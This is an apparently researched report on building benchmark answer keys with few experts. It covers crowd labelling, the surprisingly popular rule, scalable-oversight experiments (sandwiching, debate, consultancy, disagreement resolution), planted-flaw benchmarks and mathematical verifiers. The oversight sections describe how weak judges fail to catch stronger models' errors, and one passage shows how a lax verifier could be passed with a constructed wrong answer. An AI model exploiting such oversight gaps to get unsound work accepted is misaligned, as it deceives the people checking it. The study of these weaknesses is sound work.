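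| | Test clips | Crowd's match with reference | Average expert's match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B-lines | 138 | 99.3% | 91.5% |
| Discrete B-lines | 36 | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Confluent B-lines | 24 | 79.2% | 79.2% |
| All clips | 198 | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| All clips, comparing each expert with the other five | 198 | 87.4% | 80.8% |

The crowd's lead of 87.9% to 85.0% was not statistically significant. But each expert had helped set the reference, which inflated the experts' scores, as in the Polish eye study. Duggan and colleagues therefore also compared each expert with the majority of the other five. The experts' average fell to 80.8%, and the crowd's lead became significant.

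The reference was an expert consensus, so these figures measure agreement with the panel rather than accuracy. The six experts were unanimous on only 52.5% of the test clips, and Duggan and colleagues note that there is no established standard for B-lines beyond expert opinion. The crowd had also learned from the same six experts. If most of them made the same mistake, the crowd would have learned it and scored higher for repeating it, while an expert who avoided it would have scored lower. The study is good evidence that a trained crowd can predict a panel's majority label about as well as one of its members can, but it doesn't show that the crowd reads ultrasound better than an expert.

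The overall figure also overstates the crowd's accuracy because most of the clips were normal. Someone who answered "no B-lines" every time would have matched the reference on 69.7% of them. The crowd matched the reference on only 18 of the 36 clips with discrete B-lines. If all three categories count equally, the crowd scores 76.1% and the experts 78.2%, although the crowd leads by 76.9% to 71.2% when each expert is compared with the other five. An answer key for testing whether AI can find discrete B-lines should not rely on this crowd alone.

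Seven filtered opinions per clip came close to the crowd's best result, so recruiting more people would hardly have helped. Sending experts the clips that divided the crowd looks more promising, because when at least 80% of the crowd's votes agreed, the winning label matched the reference 96% of the time. The clips on which the crowd differed from the reference had often divided the experts too, so some would need adjudication rather than one more expert vote. The team should also send the experts a random sample of the clips on which the crowd agreed, for the reason the Thai eye study showed.

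The contest could have reinforced the crowd's own mistakes. Once the crowd had settled on a label for one of the 1,991 clips that the experts never saw, the app used that label to give feedback and score later users. A user who correctly disagreed with a wrong label would have lost points, and after enough such losses their votes would have stopped counting.

### Skin lesions: what the crowd could and couldn't see

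In *Agreement Between Experts and an Untrained Crowd for Identifying Dermoscopic Features*, Kentley, Weber and colleagues (2023) used the same app for dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a lit magnifying lens. Centaur Labs, the company behind the app, took part in both studies.

The researchers first asked 20 experts to look for 31 features in 248 images of pigmented lesions, with five experts on each image. Agreement was poor to moderate on all but seven features. The researchers therefore merged the 31 features into nine broader ones, so the crowd did not attempt the fine distinctions that the experts had struggled with. They then dropped three of the nine because agreement was very poor and there were too few examples.

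For the remaining six, a feature counted as present if at least three of the five experts had seen it and absent if none had. The app taught and tested users on these clear cases, and the analysis excluded anyone who scored below 83%. Dermatologists then did the same task on the app. The figures below are median kappas.

| Feature | Between crowd members | Between dermatologists | Crowd members against dermatologists' majority |
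|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Globules | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lines | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Network structures | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Regression structures (such as scar-like pale areas) | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Vessels | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Network structures were among the easiest to identify because they have a distinctive grid pattern. Dots and globules were difficult for both groups. Globules are larger than 0.1 mm, but some images had no scale, so raters couldn't reliably tell the two apart, and more training would not have solved this.

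Crowd members agreed with each other more on vessels than on any other feature, yet they agreed less with the dermatologists' majority. The tutorial left out several of the six vessel types, so the crowd had probably learned an incomplete rule and applied it consistently. A team that measured only agreement within the crowd would not have noticed this.

Calling these users "untrained" is also misleading. Of the 190 who gave details, half were physicians or medical students, and two were dermatologists. Kentley and colleagues acknowledge this. In the ultrasound study, people with medical experience supplied 65% of the opinions that counted. Neither study shows that the general public would do as well.

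### The surprisingly popular rule

A majority vote discards the correct answer when only a minority knows it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a way to find that answer without testing anyone. Each person gives an answer and predicts what percentage of the others will choose each option. The rule selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

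Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, give a clear example. Is Reno, Nevada, east or west of Los Angeles? Most people say east, because most of Nevada is east of most of California, but Reno is actually further west. Suppose 30% of people know this and expect only 15% of others to agree with them. The other 70% say "east" and expect 90% to agree, which leaves 10% for "west". The average prediction for "west" is

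0.30 × 15% + 0.70 × 10% = 11.5%

The actual share is 30%, so "west" is surprisingly popular and the rule selects it.

The rule works because people who know the right answer often also know the common mistake, while people who make the mistake don't expect much disagreement. Prelec and colleagues prove that it selects the best answer for the available evidence if the crowd is very large and made up of ideal reasoners who understand how votes would split if each possible answer were correct.

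The rule also worked fairly well with real people, making 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 items. It cut errors by 48% on questions about US state capitals but by only 14% on general trivia, where most of the average predictions were close to an even split and so gave the rule little useful information.

The surprisingly popular rule also helped experts. Art professionals looking at a $100,000 artwork had about a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, and their majority verdict was right only about 10% of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and majority voting counted that shared assumption once for every voter. The rule lowered the support needed for a verdict of "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

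But the rule works only if the informed minority is large enough for the right answer to get more support than the crowd predicts on average. Suppose two specialists in a crowd of 100 know the right answer and expect 2% support for it, while the other 98 people expect 10%. The average prediction is 9.8% and the actual share is 2%, so the rule picks the majority's answer. In a field with a handful of specialists, an open crowd may not include even two of them.

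The rule can also promote a false belief. If 20% of people believe a myth and expect 30% to share it, while everyone else expects 5%, the average prediction is 10%, so the myth's 20% support makes it surprisingly popular. A team can't tell from the votes whether such a minority is informed or misinformed, so it should check the rule on items with known answers before relying on it.

Later tests with people found smaller benefits. Rutchick and colleagues applied the rule to forecasts of American football games, elections and basketball games. Among all the football participants, the rule was right 51.4% of the time, against 53.9% for majority voting. Among those with the best scores on a football quiz, it was right 60.2% of the time, against 59.0%. The rule also had a small advantage among basketball enthusiasts and people who did well on a politics quiz. It worked best after the researchers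 had used a test to identify knowledgeable people, which is a slight drawback because the rule is supposed to find them without one.

*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) uses the same information differently. Each person estimates the probability that a statement is true and predicts the average of the others' estimates. The larger the gap between the two numbers, the more weight their estimate gets. On 500 school science statements, this method scored 6.6 points higher than a simple average on a 100-point accuracy scale. It had no clear advantage over the best alternatives on the easiest statements, where nearly everyone was likely to know the answer.

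Crowds of language models seem to lack the minority that the rule needs. Because the models tend to share mistakes, there may be none that both knows the answer and expects the others to miss it. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found no consistent benefit from the rule across four sets of questions and five models. On a yes-or-no subset of Humanity's Last Exam, the rule was wrong 80% of the time. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four models judged 871 code-review items, and the rule was about one point less accurate than majority voting.

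### What can be taught from examples

Crowds do best on tasks that can be taught by example, even if defining the task took an expert. Experts had to decide what counts as a confluent B-line, but other people could learn to recognise one from enough clips that experts had labelled. Individual users of the ultrasound app reached 80% to 81% agreement with the reference after about 75 test clips. Kentley and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which South Korean students learned to identify malaria-infected blood cells about as accurately as experts after three hours of training.

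Examples can't teach a distinction that experts don't make consistently. *Learning from crowds in digital pathology using scalable variational Gaussian processes* (López-Pérez, Amgad et al., 2021) used breast cancer images in which 20 medical students and recent graduates had outlined different tissues. Senior pathologists' outlines overlapped by 0.87 for tumour but only 0.52 for areas of immune cells, on a scale where 1 means identical. The students received regular feedback, but two senior pathologists still had to correct their outlines.

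López-Pérez and colleagues found that a model trained on the uncorrected outlines could compete with one trained on the corrected versions if it also learned how reliable each student was on each type of tissue. This is encouraging for people who need training data, because a model can average out scattered errors. But it helps an evaluation team less, since any wrong label in an answer key can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong.

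Examples also help little when every item needs different knowledge. A crowd could learn to recognise one springtail species from a hundred labelled photographs, but a hundred refereed proofs would not prepare it to find the gap in the next one. Non-experts would need help with the reasoning on each item, perhaps from an AI system that argues for an answer.

Even when a task is teachable, the method saves expert time only on large sets. The six ultrasound experts spent about ten hours in total on 393 clips so that the crowd could label another 1,991. If the benchmark had needed only 200 clips, the experts could have labelled them all in about half that time.

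## Non-experts who judge with help from AI

When every item requires different knowledge, a non-expert can question a language model for as long as they like, at little cost. But the model is sometimes wrong, and the non-expert usually can't tell when. Researchers who study *scalable oversight* look for ways for people to supervise or check AI work that they couldn't reliably judge unaided.

The narrower question for an evaluation team is whether a non-expert's labels, made with a model's help, are any better than the model's own. If they aren't, paying the non-expert doesn't improve the labels.

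### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called *sandwiching* to test such methods. It has that name because the model knows more about the task than the non-experts but less than the experts. The non-experts use the model however they like to get the right answers, without help from the experts. At the end, the experts measure how well the non-experts did.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment of this kind. The researchers hired ten people and gave five of them multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions from school to professional level. The other five answered multiple-choice questions from QuALITY about stories of around 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that kept them from reading a whole story. Participants answered 100 questions while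 chatting with an AI assistant and another 100 alone.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, vote weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People who simply chatted with the model did much better than either the model alone or they themselves did without it. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the chat between questions to check whether the model's answers contradicted each other.

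The experiment was easier than real labelling in several ways. An existing answer key replaced the experts. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. People labelling new items don't get that feedback. Bowman and colleagues also dropped one participant from each test for scoring too well alone (84% and 89%), since people who outperform the model don't fit the design, which left four people per test.

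Confidence was a poor guide to which labels to trust. On MMLU, the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong.

### What the participants already knew

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simple explanation for the MMLU result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and taken the model's word on the rest. On average, they sent the model fewer messages on questions they got right than on those they got wrong (4.5 against 5.6, and 3.6 against 5.8 in a repeat of the experiment). If the gains had come mainly from cross-examining the model, one might expect longer conversations to produce more correct answers. This evidence is suggestive at most, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations.

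A rough calculation supports the explanation. MMLU questions have four options, so someone who knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the others will score *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). A score of 57.2% implies that *k* is about 43%. If that person copied the model on the remaining 57% of questions, and the model was right on 57.2% of those, the total would be

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.756

The participants actually scored 75.4%. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard, so participants may have done some checking too, but little checking is needed to explain their score. For QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%. Participants in that test could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between long conversations and wrong answers on QuALITY.

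Dividing the work like this makes sense when people and models know different things. It is much less useful for identifying springtails. Someone who can identify almost none of the species will copy almost all of the model's answers, so the answer key will be about as accurate as the model.

### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, using questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose each person's questions so that GPT-3.5, asked directly, had answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time. They answered alone, questioned the model, and then answered again.

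Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Copying the model's original answers would have given them 75%, and the difference was statistically significant.

Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model happened to argue for the right answer this time. In 40, participants noticed that it contradicted itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. So people can sometimes catch a model's mistakes, but their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 18% of its correct answers, which outnumbered its wrong ones three to one.

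Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, although those participants did better on the questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

Participants in the second experiment had much more time and were paid much more. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, paying them $17.50 per question for about 20 minutes of online research. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning before they started, and the answer was again right 75% of the time. Half also received research suggestions from GPT-4. They scored 73%, while those without suggestions scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert to useful information.

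Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after doing their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. For example, a participant who finds that three claims in a wrong answer are true may trust its conclusion more, although the mistake is in a fourth. Some of the increase could instead come from web pages that misled GPT-4 and might mislead a neutral reader too. Offering later participants a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not remove the effect.

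Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people is a small sample, but the results suggest that seeing the model's answer moves the accuracy of both good and bad researchers towards the model's. A team that can use items with known answers to identify good researchers might get more accurate labels by hiding the model's answer from them.

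There is another reason to worry about labels that follow a model, which is that they favour that model. The labels from the first experiment match GPT-3.5's original answers about 77% of the time. If a team used them as an answer key, GPT-3.5 would therefore score 77%. A rival that is also right 75% of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the key's, would score

0.75 × 0.71 + 0.25 × 0.29 = 0.605

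The second term is needed because two wrong answers always match when there are only two options. Two equally good systems would end up 16 points apart. Real models share many mistakes, so the gap would usually be smaller, but a team should still avoid testing the model that helped write the key.

### Debate and consultancy

In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, on the theory that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In *consultancy*, a single model argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it.

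Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for debate, and they often make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge who always believed this consultant would be right only 50% of the time, so the baseline is easy to beat. *Open consultancy*, in which the model argues for its own answer, is a harder baseline because a judge can reach 75% just by agreeing with a model that is right 75% of the time. The second Recchia experiment used open consultancy.

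In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements on ten scientific and technical topics, including supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In debates, each side made three arguments of up to 100 words. In consultancies, the model defended an assigned statement and the judge could ask the model questions.

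| | Sample | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, consultancy | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One judge, debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote of three weighted by confidence | The same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the 92 debate judges, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched from the right one to the wrong one. That gain was statistically significant, and so were the gains from voting. Consultancy raised people's confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale but didn't make them more accurate.

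The starting figure of 41.3% is below chance. Carro and colleagues had balanced the sample so that about half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, and had written false statements to fit that belief. Much of the improvement therefore only brings judges back up to chance. With 92 judges, a 95% interval around the final 57.6% runs from roughly 47% to 68%, so these data can't rule out that judges who have read a debate do no better than chance. The final difference between debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

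The researchers formed the voting groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate but never met. The result is close to the 65% expected from a majority vote of three independent raters who are each right 60% of the time. When other participants discussed a debate with each other, their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their confidence rose again.

Results were mixed when language models acted as the judges. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop was not quite significant, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies did no better. Judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer, and they did so more often when their original answer was right.

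### How far 65% is from a usable label

Labels that are right 58% or 65% of the time are nowhere near good enough for an answer key. If mistakes fall at random, the two-option calculation used above for the rival model gives these scores:

| True accuracy | Score on a 58% key | Score on a 65% key |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 62.0% |
| 80% | 54.8% | 59.0% |

A ten-point difference between two systems shrinks to 1.6 points on the first key and 3 points on the second. Detecting a 1.6-point gap as reliably as a ten-point one would take dozens of times as many items, which a team short of raters could hardly label. The real situation would be worse, because people and weak systems may well accept the same plausible falsehoods.

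Keeping only the confident judgements helps a little. When people had read a debate and rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% of their judgements were right. But only about a quarter of the judgements met that threshold.

GPT-5.2 was right on 84.9% of these statements without reading any debate, so it would have been a better source of labels than the human judges. Debate therefore improved the judgement of people who were not the best available raters for the task. The statements concern published facts that were probably in the models' training data, so this result is weak evidence of how models would do on questions that nobody has written about.

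### Why a hidden text makes debate look stronger

Some earlier experiments produced much better results for debate. Both Carro and colleagues and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explain that those experiments typically gave the debaters a story that the judge could not see. When the judge could see everything, debate often gave no advantage over answering directly.

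Suppose the question is whether a character in the story repaid a loan. A judge who hasn't read the story can only guess. When the honest debater quotes the sentence in which the character hands over the money, the judge knows the answer. In some of these experiments, the judge could also see that a quotation was genuine. The debate helps by finding the one fact the judge lacks, which anyone who can read can use.

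A non-expert identifying a springtail, by contrast, can see the photograph but doesn't know which features matter or what each one looks like. If the debaters disagree about whether the arrangement of bristles rules out the rare species, neither can quote a sentence that settles the matter for someone who has never studied springtails. The results with hidden stories are therefore evidence that debate can pass information to a judge who is able to use it, but they are much weaker evidence about whether debate can make up for missing expertise.

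### One critic for a weak judge

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues published a test of whether debate, with no information hidden, could supply better *reward labels*, the verdicts that determine whether a model in training is rewarded for its answer. A strong model solved a problem, a second copy of it acted as critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a computer could mark. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the solver defended its own answer to the judge with no critic.

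The judges' score was macro-F1, which weights recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones equally, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models tested and didn't help in the other two. One of the three gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. The critic helped mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong solutions.

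Pairs succeeded when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections itself. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from one unsuccessful pair, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues present this pattern as a hypothesis.

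The critic's first message produced all the gain, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. A team could therefore use a shorter procedure in which one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and a judge decides. Experts can use the same kind of critique when they recheck a finished answer key. But a team needs items with known answers to find out whether its critic is better than its judge. Elasky and colleagues also leave open whether their result carries over to fields where no program can mark the work.

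### Getting the models to settle it themselves

In July 2026, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, proposed dropping the contest altogether. Their procedure, *disagreement resolution*, works as follows:

1. Two strong models answer a question independently and give their reasons. The procedure applies when their answers differ.
2. Each model reads the other's argument and identifies the *crux*, the specific premise or step on which they disagree.
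3. Each decides whether to keep its answer or adopt the other's, and explains why.
4. They repeat this until they agree or have had five turns.
5. A weaker judge reads the exchange and gives a final answer.

The researchers tried it on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA (a larger test across 285 graduate subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam. They used two pairs of strong models, and two weak language models served as judges.

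| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two models argue independently, then the judge decides | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger of the two models, without a judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. However, Jiang and colleagues used the answer key to select questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. Tossing a coin to choose between the two answers would therefore score 50%, so debate did not help these judges. The selection also inflates every method's score, because in real use both models will sometimes be wrong.

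The judge had little effect on the labels, because the models agreed on at least 96% of questions and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the answer they agreed on in 605 of 607 cases. The labels are in effect the two models' shared answers. On average, these were slightly less accurate than the stronger model alone, although one pair did better than its stronger member (67.6% against 64.9%). The procedure might still be useful to a team that doesn't know which model is stronger, but it provides no independent check. When discussion leads the models to agree on a wrong answer, a judge who accepts every consensus will accept it too.

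### From known answers to unknown ones

All of these experiments used questions with established answers, which were needed to calculate accuracy. A team with almost no experts wants labels for questions that don't yet have such answers, so it would have to extrapolate from the measured accuracy. There are good reasons to expect that estimate to be too optimistic.

Questions with known answers are usually easier and better documented, so models have read more about them, and the models' mistakes are easier to expose because reliable evidence exists. In Jiang and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the strong models, disagreement resolution was about 67% accurate on GPQA, 65% on SuperGPQA and only 38% on Humanity's Last Exam. For the other pair of models, accuracy fell from about 76% to 61%. Some of the drop may come from faulty answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam, but a team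 that had tested the method only on GPQA would have had no warning of it.

Non-experts also have less to contribute as the questions get harder. Bowman and colleagues' participants are the only people in these experiments who clearly beat the model they used, and they apparently did so largely with knowledge the model lacked. Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models learn more. They recommend comparing every new method with simply accepting the model's answer, and testing whether the method still works as problems get harder. Carro and colleagues' results with human judges don't allow that comparison, because the consultant argued for assigned statements and the study doesn't report the debating model's accuracy on its own.

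A field with only one or two experts can still run a proper sandwiching experiment. Non-experts label the new items with whatever AI help they like, and an expert then labels a random sample of the same items without seeing their answers. This measures how often the method agrees with the expert on the questions that matter, so the team doesn't have to extrapolate from an easier test. The comparison depends on the expert being right, and it is impossible for questions that no living expert can answer.

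A mathematical guarantee would be better still. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person can safely accept a claim after a series of small checks, whatever the model says in its defence. One example is checking the product of two large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Working out the whole product by hand is laborious, but a wrong product passes a quick random test at most half of the time. It therefore has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five tests. If the person also makes a mistake on 2% of the tests, that limit rises to 0.52⁵, or about 4%, and a correct product passes all five about 90% of the time.

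The guarantee requires knowing in advance an upper limit on how often a false claim could pass each check and another on how often the person will make a mistake. Zhang and colleagues leave each application to supply these limits. In their simulations on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, a language model acted as the checker and no such limits were available. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the question is whether a specimen is the rare springtail or the common one, for example, nobody knows how often a non-expert would accept a wrong explanation, because every step may sound right to them.

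## Questions whose answers can be checked without an expert

Anyone with a computer can check a matrix product, but identifying a springtail from a photograph takes a specialist. A team that writes its own questions can favour ones that are easy to check, and use the specialist's time to design questions instead of labelling answers.

If a specialist identifies a colony of springtails living in a laboratory jar, a technician can photograph a hundred of their offspring and give every photograph the same label, so one expert judgement produces a hundred test items. But if the specialist got the colony wrong, all hundred labels are wrong, and species that won't breed in a jar never appear in the test. AI researchers use more elaborate methods that have much the same weaknesses.

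### Planted errors

It is hard to say which of two unrelated research plans is sounder, because they differ in so many ways. It is easier to take a sound plan and damage it. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, made 1,858 test items this way from published machine learning papers:

1. A language model extracts the details of one experiment from a paper that a leading conference had singled out for a talk or spotlight. It writes them up as a proposal of about 1,000 words.
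2. The model plans a flaw, such as tuning one method more carefully than its rival, and edits the proposal to introduce it. The median edit changes 2% of the text.
3. Automatic checks discard the pair if the edit doesn't change the experiment, if a reader would need the paper to spot the flaw, or if odd wording gives it away.
4. The system under test reads both versions and chooses the sounder one, once in each order.

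The original is always the correct answer. It only has to be better than the damaged version. A system gets credit only if it chooses the original in both orders, so guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%.

The answer key is correct only if each planted flaw is a real flaw, so Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 items in two stages. Each validator first saw the two versions in random order, with the differences highlighted, and wrote down which was sounder and why. The researchers then revealed the original and the intended flaw, and the validator judged the item valid, ambiguous or invalid. As with Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators, a persuasive description may have swayed some validators' final verdicts.

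| Strong models that chose the original (out of three) | Items in the benchmark | Items reviewed | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 66% |
| One | 229 | 43 | 74% |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 94% |
| Three | 963 | 41 | 93% |

The validators accepted 79% of the items they saw, but the sample deliberately included many hard items. Weighting each row by its size in the benchmark gives an estimated acceptance rate of 86%, with a 95% interval from 81% to 91%. At those rates, about 250 of the 1,858 items are doubtful, and about 160 of these are among the 519 that at most one of the three models got right. The doubtful labels are therefore concentrated in the hardest items, where they can distort a ranking most.

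In most of the rejected items, the validators accepted that the edit had changed the method but thought the new version was a reasonable alternative. Construction guarantees that the two versions differ, but deciding that one is worse takes judgement. Only one person reviewed each item, so the study does not measure how often a second validator would have agreed. Specialism was still a constraint, and 82 of the 210 items came from papers outside the benchmark that were chosen to suit the validators' expertise.

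Planted errors are also probably easier to find than natural ones. A real proposal may have several weaknesses that interact, and reviewers don't have a sound version that differs in only one place to compare it with. Ebadian and colleagues measured how much this comparison helps by having models score each version separately. Every model did worse, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 was still the best, but it gave the original the higher score only 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Success on an item in one format was only weakly correlated with success on it in the other (0.17 to 0.26), so the two formats seem to test partly different skills.

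A language model also wrote the flaws, so they are the kind a language model can produce. Human researchers make mistakes because they don't know something or forget to check it, and nobody knows how often each kind occurs. A team could test whether planted flaws resemble natural errors by giving the same judges both planted flaws and errors from corrected or retracted papers, although those papers provide only the errors that somebody noticed. Until someone does this, a low score on planted errors is good evidence that a system can't be trusted to review research, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can.

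### Programs that test an answer

Some mathematical objects are very hard to find but easy to recognise. Open Problems, a benchmark in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* series, asks for objects of this kind that mathematicians have looked for without success. Each problem comes with a *verifier*, a program that tests whatever a system submits, in place of an answer key.

The task in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois*, one of these problems, was to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose Galois group is M23. Such a polynomial has 23 roots, the values at which it equals zero. Its *Galois group* is the set of rearrangements of the roots under which every true equation between them with rational coefficients stays true. For most polynomials of this degree, all 2.6 × 10²² possible rearrangements qualify. M23 is a particular set of 10,200,960 of them. It was the only one of the 26 "sporadic" groups for which nobody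 had yet found a polynomial. The coefficients had to be whole numbers of fewer than 100 digits.

A quick test is to pick a prime number *p* and factorise the polynomial using only remainders after division by *p*. For all but a few primes, the degrees of the factors match the cycle lengths of some rearrangement in the Galois group. Rearrangements in M23 have only 12 patterns of cycle lengths, one of which is a 2-cycle, a 7-cycle and a 14-cycle. None of the patterns includes a 13-cycle, so a factor of degree 13 would rule out M23.

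Passing the test is strong evidence in some cases. An obvious alternative to M23 is A23, the group that contains half of all the rearrangements. A polynomial with group A23 shows one of the 12 patterns at only about 12% of primes, so it would pass at ten random primes less than once in a billion attempts. The mathematician Noam Elkies used factorisations of this kind to quickly convince himself that a related polynomial had the group M23.

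But a verifier that accepted any polynomial showing only permitted patterns would accept the one whose roots are 2cos(2π*k*/47), for *k* from 1 to 23. This polynomial would pass at every prime that gives a valid test, because its Galois group has just 23 members, all of which also belong to M23. Mathematicians have known such polynomials for a very long time, so a textbook exercise would be accepted as a major advance.

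The programmer could then also require a 2, 7, 14 pattern, which that polynomial never shows. But if the program always used the first 50 primes, someone could still get a wrong polynomial past it by choosing a suitable pattern at each prime and using the Chinese remainder theorem to build one polynomial that has them all. Its coefficients would need at most 92 digits, and its group would almost certainly not be M23. Only an exact calculation of the group rules out every wrong polynomial.

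In *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026) did that calculation in August with the algebra program Magma, for a polynomial whose coefficients have at most 14 digits. They had found the polynomial partly through numerical approximations with no control over the errors, and used several AI models in their work. None of this weakens the result, because the final check doesn't depend on how they found the polynomial.

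However, a verifier can't determine who deserves credit for a solution. Epoch AI relied on the authors' accounts and listed the problem as solved by humans, because it was unclear whether AI had supplied the core ideas. In September it added a "human + AI" category for cases where AI was instrumental.

Some verifiers in the benchmark test less than the mathematicians wanted. Epoch AI's *Surface with a High Number of Singularities* required a surface with at least eight singular points (places where it isn't smooth), although the aim was a general method for producing arbitrarily many. A one-off example with eight would have met the requirement. For the problem in Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of Q_2*, the verifier accepted an answer from Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Four weeks later the answer was still unproven, and two mathematicians have since written up a solution.

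Verifiers can also miss correct answers. In July, Epoch AI removed the surface problem and one about knots because their verifiers did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. Other problems may have no solution, or only solutions too large for the program to handle. Epoch AI estimates in *About FrontierMath* that the share of unsolvable problems is very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40%. A system's failure on any one problem is therefore hard to interpret.

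### Formal proof

Most open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement, and a verifier of this kind can't test such a proof. A computer can check proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes both the statement and the proof as code, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps.

If Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the statement as written in the code follows from the axioms. People still have to check that the code matches what they meant. Suppose someone formalises Goldbach's conjecture as "every even number is the sum of two primes", forgetting to exclude 2. A system could disprove this by showing that 2 is not the sum of two primes. Lean would correctly accept the disproof, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

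Sometimes the original question is ambiguous. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a problem by Paul Erdős that depends on the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several definitions. An AI system disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, while it was still open under a third. A mathematician has to decide which of these counts as the answer to Erdős's question.

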